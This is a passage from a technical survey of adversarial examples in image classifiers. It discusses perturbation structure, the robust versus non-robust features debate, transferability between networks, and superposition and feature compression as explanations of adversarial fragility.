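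Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the image in place and removing parts of the perturbation. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this one small square at a time. For each square, they recorded how much the true class's logit recovered and how much the target's logit fell. They classified that part of δ as mainly suppressing the true class if the recovery was more than twice the fall, mainly promoting the target if the fall was more than twice the recovery, and balanced otherwise. The suppressing parts matched the regions of the image that the network used to recognise the true class, and the promoting parts matched those it used for the target.

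This is evidence that the attack depends on the image's content, but it concerns the effect on the two logits and does not give the correlation between r and the clean features.

### The image's own pattern in reverse

Image-specific perturbations also contain a trace of the image, which becomes visible when many of them are averaged. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked each of 200 ImageNet images on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the image per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each image. Perturbations from a single network looked like noise, but the averages from untargeted attacks showed the outline of the object with its pixel values reversed. Adding this pattern lowers the object's contrast, so the researchers called it the "masking effect".

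People shown only the averaged perturbations picked the original image's class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. Because of limited resources, the comparison between averaged and single-network perturbations used VGG-16 instead of people. For one iterative gradient attack, VGG-16's accuracy was 56% on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% on the single-network ones, where guessing gives 5%. These tests show that the perturbation contains information about the image. They do not measure whether the relation is negative, since people can also recognise an object in a photographic negative.

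The object's outline was also the most damaging part. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation inside the object, average accuracy over four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. When they kept only the part outside the object, accuracy fell to between 61% and 69%, although that part covered a larger area. The results were similar without added noise, so the noisy copies did not create the pattern.

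Averaging over networks removes what is specific to each one, which could include much of what makes an attack work on that network. The masking effect is therefore good evidence of a shared component that depends on the image, but it does not show how much of an ordinary attack this component makes up. The effect also concerns δ in the pixels, and the layers before a hidden layer could change how δ relates to the image.

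### Noise can produce a correlation without an attacker

Independent noise passing through a ReLU can produce a negative correlation between the clean features and the residual in a hidden layer.

Let a be a neuron's total before the ReLU, called its pre-activation. Now add Gaussian noise with an average of zero and standard deviation σ to a before the ReLU. With φ the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value, the average activation becomes

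aΦ(a/σ) + σφ(a/σ)

Subtracting the clean activation gives the mean residual. For positive and negative a alike, it simplifies to

σφ(a/σ) − |a|Φ(−|a|/σ)

| Pre-activation a | Clean activation | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|
| −2σ | 0 | 0.01σ |
| −σ | 0 | 0.08σ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40σ |
| σ | σ | 0.08σ |
| 2σ | 2σ | 0.01σ |

The mean residual is always positive because the ReLU cuts off negative values. If a = 0, upward noise raises the activation and downward noise has no effect. If a is far above zero, upward and downward noise nearly cancel. If a is far below zero, the noise rarely switches the neuron on.

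Suppose that the pre-activations of a layer are symmetric about zero. Each value of |a| is then equally likely to belong to an inactive neuron, whose clean activation is 0, or an active one, whose clean activation is |a|. At a given |a|, the mean residual is the same for both, and it shrinks as |a| grows, so its covariance with |a| is negative. The covariance between clean activation and residual is half of this, so it is also negative.

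For Gaussian pre-activations with the same standard deviation as the noise, the correlation between the clean activations and the residual is about −0.09 for a single draw of noise. Averaging the residual over many draws strengthens the correlation to about −0.47, because it removes most of the randomness but keeps the bias. The plain cosine for a single draw has the opposite sign, about +0.07, because it does not subtract the residual's positive average.

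The correlation also depends on whether the pre-activations are distributed symmetrically around zero. If half of them were at −3σ and half at σ, the inactive neurons would barely change while the active ones would rise by 0.08σ on average, so the correlation would be positive.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* reports that adversarial examples activate channels, the feature maps in a convolutional layer, more strongly and more uniformly than natural images do. By the same calculation, independent noise before a ReLU could cause both effects, since it raises the average activation of every neuron, and raises it more for weakly active neurons than for strongly active ones.

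*CIFS* (Yan, 2021) reports that attacks over-activated channels that count against the correct class and under-activated those that count towards it. This noise model does not predict that pattern. Noise just before the ReLU cannot lower a neuron's average activation, so a true fall in the useful channels would be evidence of a directed change. But the channel plots described in the paper divide each set of averages by its largest value, so a channel can appear to fall when its activation has increased. For example, if two channels rise from 10 and 5 to 12 and 5.5, the second falls from 0.50 to 0.46 on this scale. The absolute values would show whether the useful channels truly fell.

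### What a convincing test would compare

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, provide a partial model. They compared attacks with random input noise of about the same length, and measured the residual in the features just before the logits. The attack's residual was significantly longer than the noise's and had a larger dot product with the readout direction between the true and wrong classes. For the noise, they used the largest dot product with any readout direction, which makes the comparison stricter.

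A dot product with the clean features grows with the length of r as well as with its alignment, so matching the sizes of the adversarial and noise perturbations at the input does not separate length from alignment. A test of the clean–residual correlation should also increase the noise until its residual is as long as the adversarial one at the layer being tested. A second control would add noise directly to that layer's pre-activations, where the noise is independent of them by construction. Measuring the correlation before and after the ReLU would then show how much of it the ReLU creates.

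Pairing each residual with the clean features of a different image would show whether the correlation depends on the particular image. The residual would then contain no reversed copy of the features it is compared with, so any remaining correlation must come from patterns that the images share. Researchers should also report the spread ratio k and the projection of r on the readout direction.

The results of Zhang and colleagues date from 2020, and there are few direct measurements of this kind from 2025 and 2026. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) uses the PCC for a different purpose, to compare the logits of different universal perturbations with one another.

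*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* correlates the profile of an attack on a narrow hidden layer with the profile of an attack on the pixels, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 2 out of 255, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Pixel attacks therefore followed the layer's geometry closely when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only weakly when there was one dimension per class.

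## Does the perturbation carry features of another class?

A perturbation can change a network's label by adding patterns that the network normally uses to recognise the new class, or by exploiting a quirk of that network that has nothing to do with either class. Measurements inside the network can't easily tell these apart, because both push its features towards the wrong class. Researchers have therefore tested whether a second network can learn anything about real photographs from the perturbations alone.

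### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, uses the word "feature" more broadly than for a neuron's activation. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is useful if y × f(x) has a positive average over the data.
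- It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks, for each image, the permitted δ that lowers y × f(x + δ) the most.
- It is useful but non-robust if the average is positive on clean images and negative under attack.

Two made-up features show the difference:

| Feature | Average on clean images | Most an attacker can lower it | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ears | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
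| Faint texture | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Ordinary training rewards a network for using both ear shape and texture, since both help it classify clean images. An attacker can then change the texture to indicate another class while the ears still look the same.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is vacuous. For any robust feature, another function agrees with it on all the real data but not on slightly altered images, so every dataset has non-robust features. The case for non-robust features therefore rests on experiments.

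### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the central experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network output a chosen target class. They then trained a new network on these images, labelled with their targets, and tested it on clean images. To a person, the perturbed images look almost unchanged, so the new labels look wrong. The targets were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always using the next class on the list. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Park and colleagues later applied the same retraining test to universal perturbations.

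| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is stronger evidence than a comparison with the 10% accuracy of guessing on CIFAR-10 suggests. Suppose the rule relabels cats as dogs, so that every training image labelled "dog" shows a cat. If the perturbations were independent noise, the new network would learn to call cats "dog" and would get nearly every clean image wrong. Its accuracy was 43.7%, so the perturbations were not independent noise. Networks with other architectures also learned from these images, so the perturbations did not merely encode the first network's weights.

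The random-target result is weaker evidence, despite its higher accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average over images labelled "cat" is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, so a new network can learn from it. With fixed targets, every image labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

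Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its clean accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target images and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target images. Robust features can therefore account for part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that they contribute to the 43.7%. A classifier with non-linear robust features might have found a larger effect.

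*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a further test that left all cat pictures out of the relabelled training images. The network still recognised clean cats, presumably because pictures of another class had been perturbed towards "cat" and given that label. It also tended to label clean frogs "truck", the target class for the frog pictures in training, so it had learned from the visible shapes too.

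Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main finding of this 2019 to 2021 work in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, where they repeated the random-target test on five collections of medical images. Accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, was 59% on tissue images (11% by guessing) and 82% on a pneumonia test (50% by guessing). Because the targets were random, robust features may again have contributed.

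They also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On the tissue images, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 89% against 76%. When blur, noise and similar changes degraded the images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 25% and the adversarially trained network's to 46%. Non-robust features thus seem to improve accuracy under familiar conditions but reduce it when conditions change.

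Fine detail may mislead a network even on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Natural Jammers*, 2026) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 4.3% of ImageNet validation images that an adversarially trained one got right. Removing fine detail let the ordinary network recognise 32% of these images. Part of that gain is a selection effect, because the network had misclassified all of them and could only improve. When the researchers moved the fine detail onto other images, the wrong label followed in just 0.17% of cases, so the detail's misleading effect depended on the image around it.

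### Adversarial examples without another class's features

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also avoid the features that a new network could learn. The modified attack lowers the sum of two losses:

- the attacked network's loss for the target class
- the average loss of ten other networks for the true class

The second term keeps the other networks' predictions correct while the first network misclassifies the example. All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. In the table, "transfer" is the share of examples that a newly trained network classifies as the target class. The last column shows the results of repeating the fixed-target experiment.

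| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfer | Clean accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Modified, ℓ∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Modified, ℓ2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Networks trained on the modified examples gave 71% to 76% of clean images the label that the rule assigned to their class. They had learned from the visible shapes and ignored the perturbations, as they would have ignored noise. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs". Their perturbations lack usable features of the target class, but they may contain other features, because the second term rewards perturbations that make the true class more obvious to the other networks.

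Bugs also differ from independent noise. They fooled the attacked network almost every time, whereas random noise within the same ℓ∞ limit (8 on the 255 scale) rarely changes a label. They must therefore push that network's features along its readout direction, even though this has little effect on other networks.

Bugs can also arise when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran made images that were all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But after a ResNet18 fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

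Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples while networks still rely on non-robust features. They also pointed out that the examples built from bugs neither fooled other networks nor helped a network trained on them to classify ordinary images. This fits the original paper's finding that the architectures that learned most from one network's adversarial examples were also fooled by them most often.

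### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to tell the two kinds apart for each image. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their class probabilities. The score of an adversarial example is

JS(p(x), p(x + δ)) / ρ

Here p is the averaged set of probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average of this distance between a clean image from the original class and one from the new class. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the other copies' averaged probabilities as much as swapping the image for a real one of the new class typically would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changed those probabilities, so the perturbation counts as a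 bug.

The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.10. The middle column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Limit per pixel, out of 255 | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
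| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weak attacks therefore find many bugs, while strong ones mostly change features that other copies share. But the first figure falls from 64.3% to 23.1% when the cutoff is 0.01 instead of 0.10.

These shares don't show how many images are affected. Accuracy under attack suggests that the weakest attack on the ordinary network changed the correct label of about 28% of images, while an attack with a limit of 3 changed about 90%. The number of bugs therefore roughly doubled between those limits, even though their share fell. Adversarial training seems to postpone bugs to larger perturbations. At a limit of 5, bugs affected about 4% of all images in the adversarially trained network and 14% in the ordinary one, but at a limit of 16 they affected about 18% in the adversarially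 trained network.

SAM removed many bugs without making the features more robust. The smallest perturbation that changed the shared features had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.38 with or without SAM, and 1.61 after adversarial training.

Two checks support the score. The first repeated the retraining experiment. Training on PGD examples gave 62.0% clean accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, while training on bugs made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The second applied flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95% of the time, but 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label. This may be one reason why noise restored so many labels in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, which used attacks that stayed as close as possible to the original image.

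The score assumes that a change shared by all the copies reflects a feature of the data, but copies with the same architecture and training could also share a flaw. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

### Perturbations that a linear classifier can sort

Perturbations can carry a label even when the network has learned nothing about the classes. In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved that perturbations are linearly separable by label for a network with one hidden layer and random weights. This means that a single flat boundary separates the perturbations for one class from those for the other.

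The network's score is aᵀσ(Wx), where W holds the weights into m hidden neurons, σ is the ReLU and a holds the output weights. One gradient step that raises the loss gives

δ = −c × y × WᵀDa

where y is the image's true label (1 or −1), D records which ReLUs are on, and c is a positive number that depends on the image. Now take the vector v = −Wᵀa, which is the same for every image. Because y² = 1,

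y × (v · δ) = c × aᵀWWᵀDa

If each ReLU is on with probability one half, independently of the weights, then aᵀWWᵀDa has mean 1/2 and variance about 5/(4m) + 1/d, where m is the number of neurons and d is the number of pixel values. With 4,000 neurons and 3,072 pixel values, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so the mean is about 20 standard deviations above zero. The sign of v · δ then matches the label for practically every image. The full proof drops the independence assumption and also covers very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

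The gradients of different images are so similar because each image uses about half of the same neurons. The perturbation depends on the label because the attacker needs the label to compute the loss. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cats or dogs, so a classifier's ability to sort perturbations by label is not evidence that they contain features of real classes. In the 2023 conference version, the researchers present their theorem as a proof of why the retraining experiment works, but that experiment tests the new network on clean images, which the theorem does not cover.

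Zhang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient sign method throughout training. When they trained it with a very small learning rate, so that its weights changed little, a linear classifier sorted the perturbations perfectly. The linear classifier also worked well on perturbations of test images. Independent noise cannot explain this, because a classifier fitted to such noise would do no better than chance on new examples.

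With a learning rate 100 times larger, a linear classifier could no longer separate the perturbations perfectly. The researchers suggest this happened because the weights moved far from their starting values, and because the errors at the last layer carried less information about the label once the network had learned most of the images. The perturbations were still easier for a linear classifier to sort than the clean images, and a two-layer network could fit them perfectly. Changing the number of PGD steps between 5, 10 and 100 made little difference.

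### Shapes that appear in averages

Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations contain shapes that people can recognise. Independent noise cannot produce these shapes, because averaging 2,700 independent noise patterns would shrink them about 52-fold and leave no shape. In untargeted attacks, however, the shape was the original object in reverse, not an object of another class.

Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the target class. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange and strengthened the stripes. When the target for a hen was "cock", it made the comb larger and redder. Menn and colleagues call this the "generation effect". They chose pairs of similar classes because there are many ways to turn an object into a very different one, such as a car into a snake, so different networks' changes tend to cancel in the average. The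 examples therefore show that a perturbation can contain visible features of the target, but not how often it does.

The averaged perturbations also fooled networks much more often. When both kinds were rescaled to the same size per pixel, perturbations from one network cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while averaged perturbations cut it to 13.2%. Averaging also made perturbations from different attack methods more similar. Within the object's outline, the cosine similarity between them was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging.

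Menn and colleagues suggest that such visible features partly explain why networks learn from wrongly labelled images. This is plausible for random targets, where Goh found that robust features contribute, but less convincing for fixed targets, where the same test showed no contribution.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a connection between the two kinds of feature, in which non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur with larger, recognisable ones, and attacks change the small patterns. In its experiments, adversarial examples computed on robust networks transferred better than those computed on ordinary ones.

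### Why do attacks transfer between networks?

If networks learn the same features from the same data, a perturbation that changes those features should fool all of them. In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) looked for shared features directly. They trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and forced the two networks' weights to be further apart in some pairs than in others. The distance had no relation to how often an attack on one network also fooled the other.

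They then fit a linear formula to predict one network's late features from the other's. When they reduced each network's features to the single direction with the most variation, the formula explained 99.1% of the variation (R² = 0.991). The features remained strongly correlated on attacked images.

This could explain transfer. If the features of the two networks satisfy h₂ = Ah₁ + b for both clean and attacked images, with a fixed matrix A and vector b, then subtracting the clean version from the attacked one gives

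r₂ = Ar₁

A high R² does not guarantee that the residual in one network determines the residual in the other. An R² of 0.991 leaves errors about 9% as large as the typical variation in the features, and these could obscure a small residual. Fitting the residuals directly would be a better test.

Wiedeman and Wang tested whether the correlation matters by training pairs of networks with a penalty of about −log(1 − R²), which grows as the two networks' features become easier to predict from each other. In their example, R² fell to 0.605. Attacks transferred considerably less often, although the benefit shrank for larger perturbations. Average accuracy on clean digits rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. The drop in transfer is evidence that shared features contribute to it, at least on digits. Superposition could also contribute,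 if features overlap in similar ways in different networks.

Independent noise could also explain the correlation between networks, because it would leave matching residuals in both if h₂ = Ah₁ + b held for noisy images too. Transfer to a chosen class is much harder to explain with noise. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test, 52.1% of the PGD examples produced the attacker's target class in a new network. Even if noise changed every label and spread the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would produce the target only 11% of the time.

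## Why can a perturbation reach the features that a classifier relies on?

In trained networks, the directions that represent features overlap, or the class scores depend on only a small part of what separates the classes. Either weakness lets an attacker change the scores with a smaller perturbation. If every feature had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, an attacker could raise a feature only by adding real evidence for it to the image. Researchers disagree about what causes these weaknesses, and therefore about what would remove them.

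### Overlap in a dictionary

Sparse coding describes an image x as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, written x = DΓ. The columns of D are the elements, each with length 1, and Γ lists how much of each element the image contains, so most of its entries are zero. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (Romano, Aberdam and colleagues, 2018) uses this model to work out how large a perturbation δ a classifier can tolerate. The paper limits only the length of δ, so its additive-noise model does not assume independence.

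The mutual coherence μ measures the overlap between elements. It is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two different elements. It is 0 when all the elements are at right angles and 1 when two of them coincide.

An ordinary neural layer can estimate Γ in one step. It takes the dot product of the image with each element, subtracts a threshold β and sets negative results to zero. For each element, the dot product includes the element's own amount, the overlap with other active elements, and a contribution from δ. Suppose k elements are active, in amounts between a and b, and δ has length at most ε. Overlap then contributes at most kμb to an inactive element and (k − 1)μb to an active one, while δ contributes at most ε to either. The threshold has to silence every inactive element and keep every active one:

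kμb + ε < β < a − (k − 1)μb − ε

Such a threshold exists only if

k < ½(1 + a/(μb)) − ε/(μb)

The error in the estimate of Γ then has length at most √k × (ε + (k − 1)μb + β), and the perturbation cannot change the label if the clean score exceeds this bound times the length of w. A classifier is therefore stable when an image contains few elements, the elements overlap little and appear in similar amounts, and the clean score is large compared with the readout weights.

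For example, suppose there are four active elements in amounts between 1 and 2, with μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 works, and the error is at most about 1.8. Doubling μ to 0.1 cuts the permitted number of active elements from four to two. Most of the 1.8 limit does not come from the attack, because with ε = 0 the threshold could be 0.4 and the limit would still be 1.4.

In a deep network, the error from one layer becomes the ε of the next. If an error of 1.8 entered a second layer with the same values, no threshold would satisfy the condition. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly with depth unless the elements barely overlap or very few are active. Romano and colleagues connect this growth in error across layers with the error amplification that Liao and colleagues measured.

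They also analysed basis pursuit, which replaces the single step with a small optimisation problem of finding amounts that explain the image while keeping their total small. It allows up to ⅓(1 + 1/μ) active elements, or seven in the example, however much their amounts differ. Its error limit is proportional to ε, so the limit is zero when there is no attack. A network can carry out basis pursuit with feedback loops, but this takes more computation.

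The researchers used the gradient sign method to attack artificial images, each with four active dictionary elements in amounts between 1 and 2. With a dictionary of 40 elements in 100 dimensions, both the one-step layer and basis pursuit tolerated larger attacks than the theory guarantees. With 150 elements in 100 dimensions, the guarantee for the one-step layer no longer applied, and basis pursuit was clearly more accurate. Even without an attack, the guarantee requires a coherence μ below about 0.071 for four active elements in these amounts. The coherence of 150 elements in 100 dimensions cannot be below about 0.058, so only an almost perfectly arranged dictionary would qualify.

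Basis pursuit also did better on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But each network learned its own dictionary, so the networks differed in more than their method, and the researchers did not try an iterative attack such as PGD. The theory also assumes that the network's weights are the true dictionary behind the images, and nobody knows the true dictionary for photographs. High coherence removes the guarantee of safety but does not prove that a successful attack exists.

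### Superposition

A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions faces the same problem as a dictionary with too many elements, because its features cannot all be at right angles. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks do this routinely. The features in a layer add up as

h = Σ aᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is its strength. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

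fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over the other features

The second term is the interference. Most features are absent from any one image, so interference is usually small, and a neuron can remove it with a threshold.

An attacker can get past the threshold by combining many small changes that all push a target feature in the same direction. Suppose 50 features, at right angles to one another, each overlap the target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 to the target's reading, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. If the signs of the changes were random, the total change would have the same length, about 0.35, but it would typically shift the reading by only √50 × 0.005, or about 0.035.

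How much the attacker gains from interference depends on how the perturbation is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, raising the target directly adds 0.05 to its reading, while changing the other 50 features adds 0.25. If only the perturbation's total length is limited, to 0.35, raising the target directly adds 0.35, more than interference does. But raising the target directly would put real evidence for it into the image, whereas interference changes the reading and leaves the target's own strength at zero.

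In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from always to one time in ten. Networks trained on rarer features stored more features per hidden unit, and attacks damaged their reconstructions more. When the researchers computed the attack from the known feature directions, the correlation between features per unit and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

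Making networks robust through adversarial training also reduced the number of features per unit. In one pair of networks, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. Robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features per unit would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, so counting features is not enough to predict vulnerability.

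### Attacks that use unrelated classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classification instead of reconstruction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the updated version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, the input lists the evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check whether an attack had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. The network was linear and had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes.

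A made-up case with four classes in two dimensions shows how interference creates errors. The network has a direction for each class, adds evidence for the class along that direction, and computes the class's score along the same direction.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Clean evidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
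| Clean score | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Attacked evidence | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Attacked score | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.28 | −0.32 |

When the attacker changes each entry by 0.06, the network's answer switches from class 1 to class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. Half of the effect comes from classes 3 and 4, which are neither the original class nor the target. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need changes of more than 0.10, which would give class 2 the most evidence.

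The most damaging perturbation of a given length again lies along Jᵀw, the readout direction mapped back to the input. Stevinson and colleagues found that PGD perturbations were close to this direction, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. But the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so PGD should find this direction either way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, likewise note that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

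The control experiments are better evidence. When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the layer's width fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

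The same model explains why attacks transfer between networks. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, so an attack should transfer between two networks that arrange their features at the same angles. The researchers varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the data. When the evidence was independent, each network could learn a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When classes tended to appear alongside their neighbours in a fixed circular order, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

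The experiments on photographs used vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. As on CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixel attacks and the layer's geometry was stronger in narrower layers on three other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with one dimension for every five classes and 0.34 with one dimension per class. On STL-10, the corresponding correlations were 0.83 and 0.18.

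Geometry explains part of this trend. In a layer with two dimensions, a shift in a random direction that favours the target class has an average cosine of 0.64 with the readout direction towards that class, so even an attack that did not exploit interference would produce a fairly high correlation. The correlation measured for CIFAR-10 with two dimensions is higher, at 0.89, but it should be compared with about 0.64 rather than with 0.

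The pattern also appeared without a deliberately narrow layer. In the CIFAR-10 networks, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Is superposition the cause in real networks?

Researchers measure superposition differently in the toy networks and the real ones. In the toy networks, they know the features and can read each feature's direction from the weights. In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis had to infer superposition from the errors of sparse autoencoders. At a fixed number of active features, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But the activations of robust networks might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier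 to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

Shi and colleagues point to a study by Bereska and colleagues that counted features differently, by how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's features. By that measure, the number of features sometimes rose with adversarial training, particularly on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity. So whether robust networks have less superposition depends partly on how researchers measure it.

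The ResNet18 experiment also tests only one direction of causation. Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and observed the autoencoder's errors, but they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Adversarial training changes much else in a network, so less superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

The prediction about narrow networks is a more direct test, and the results do not support it. If overlap between classes were the main source of vulnerability, vision transformers with narrower layers should be easier to attack. Shi and colleagues report that the transformers' accuracy under attack was low and roughly constant across widths, though it may have been too low to reveal a difference. But the CIFAR-10 networks with ten dimensions for ten classes were still easy to attack, even though their class directions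 overlapped little. Interference at the last layer explains the pattern of the attack better than it explains why the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and leave open whether features overlap similarly in earlier layers.

### Which features does adversarial training drop?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because networks stop representing non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped when its weights were close to zero. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested.

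Elimadi tested which features the networks dropped by building data with 30 "robust" features multiplied by 6 and 70 "non-robust" features multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made that likely. Features in this experiment are non-robust because they are weak, not because an attack reverses their relation to a label. The attack is a tenth as long as the average input, and nearly all of the input's length comes from the strong features. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, the attack is about five times as large as a weak feature's value, so the network can hardly recover such a feature under attack. Elimadi also chose the four levels of sparsity because adversarial training consistently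 dropped more features at those levels. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that are small compared with the attack, but not that the non-robust features of photographs disappear in the same way.

### Feature compression

A network can also be fragile because its score depends on only a small part of what separates the classes. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the smallest perturbation that fools a network can be only about 1/√d the size of the smallest that would fool an optimal classifier, where d is the number of input values.

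The simplest data model has d points in d dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The optimal classifier gives an input the label of the nearest point. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a perturbation of one of them must be at least about half that long to change this classifier's answer. The network is linear, and its output for each class is exactly 1 at that class's point and 0 at all the others.

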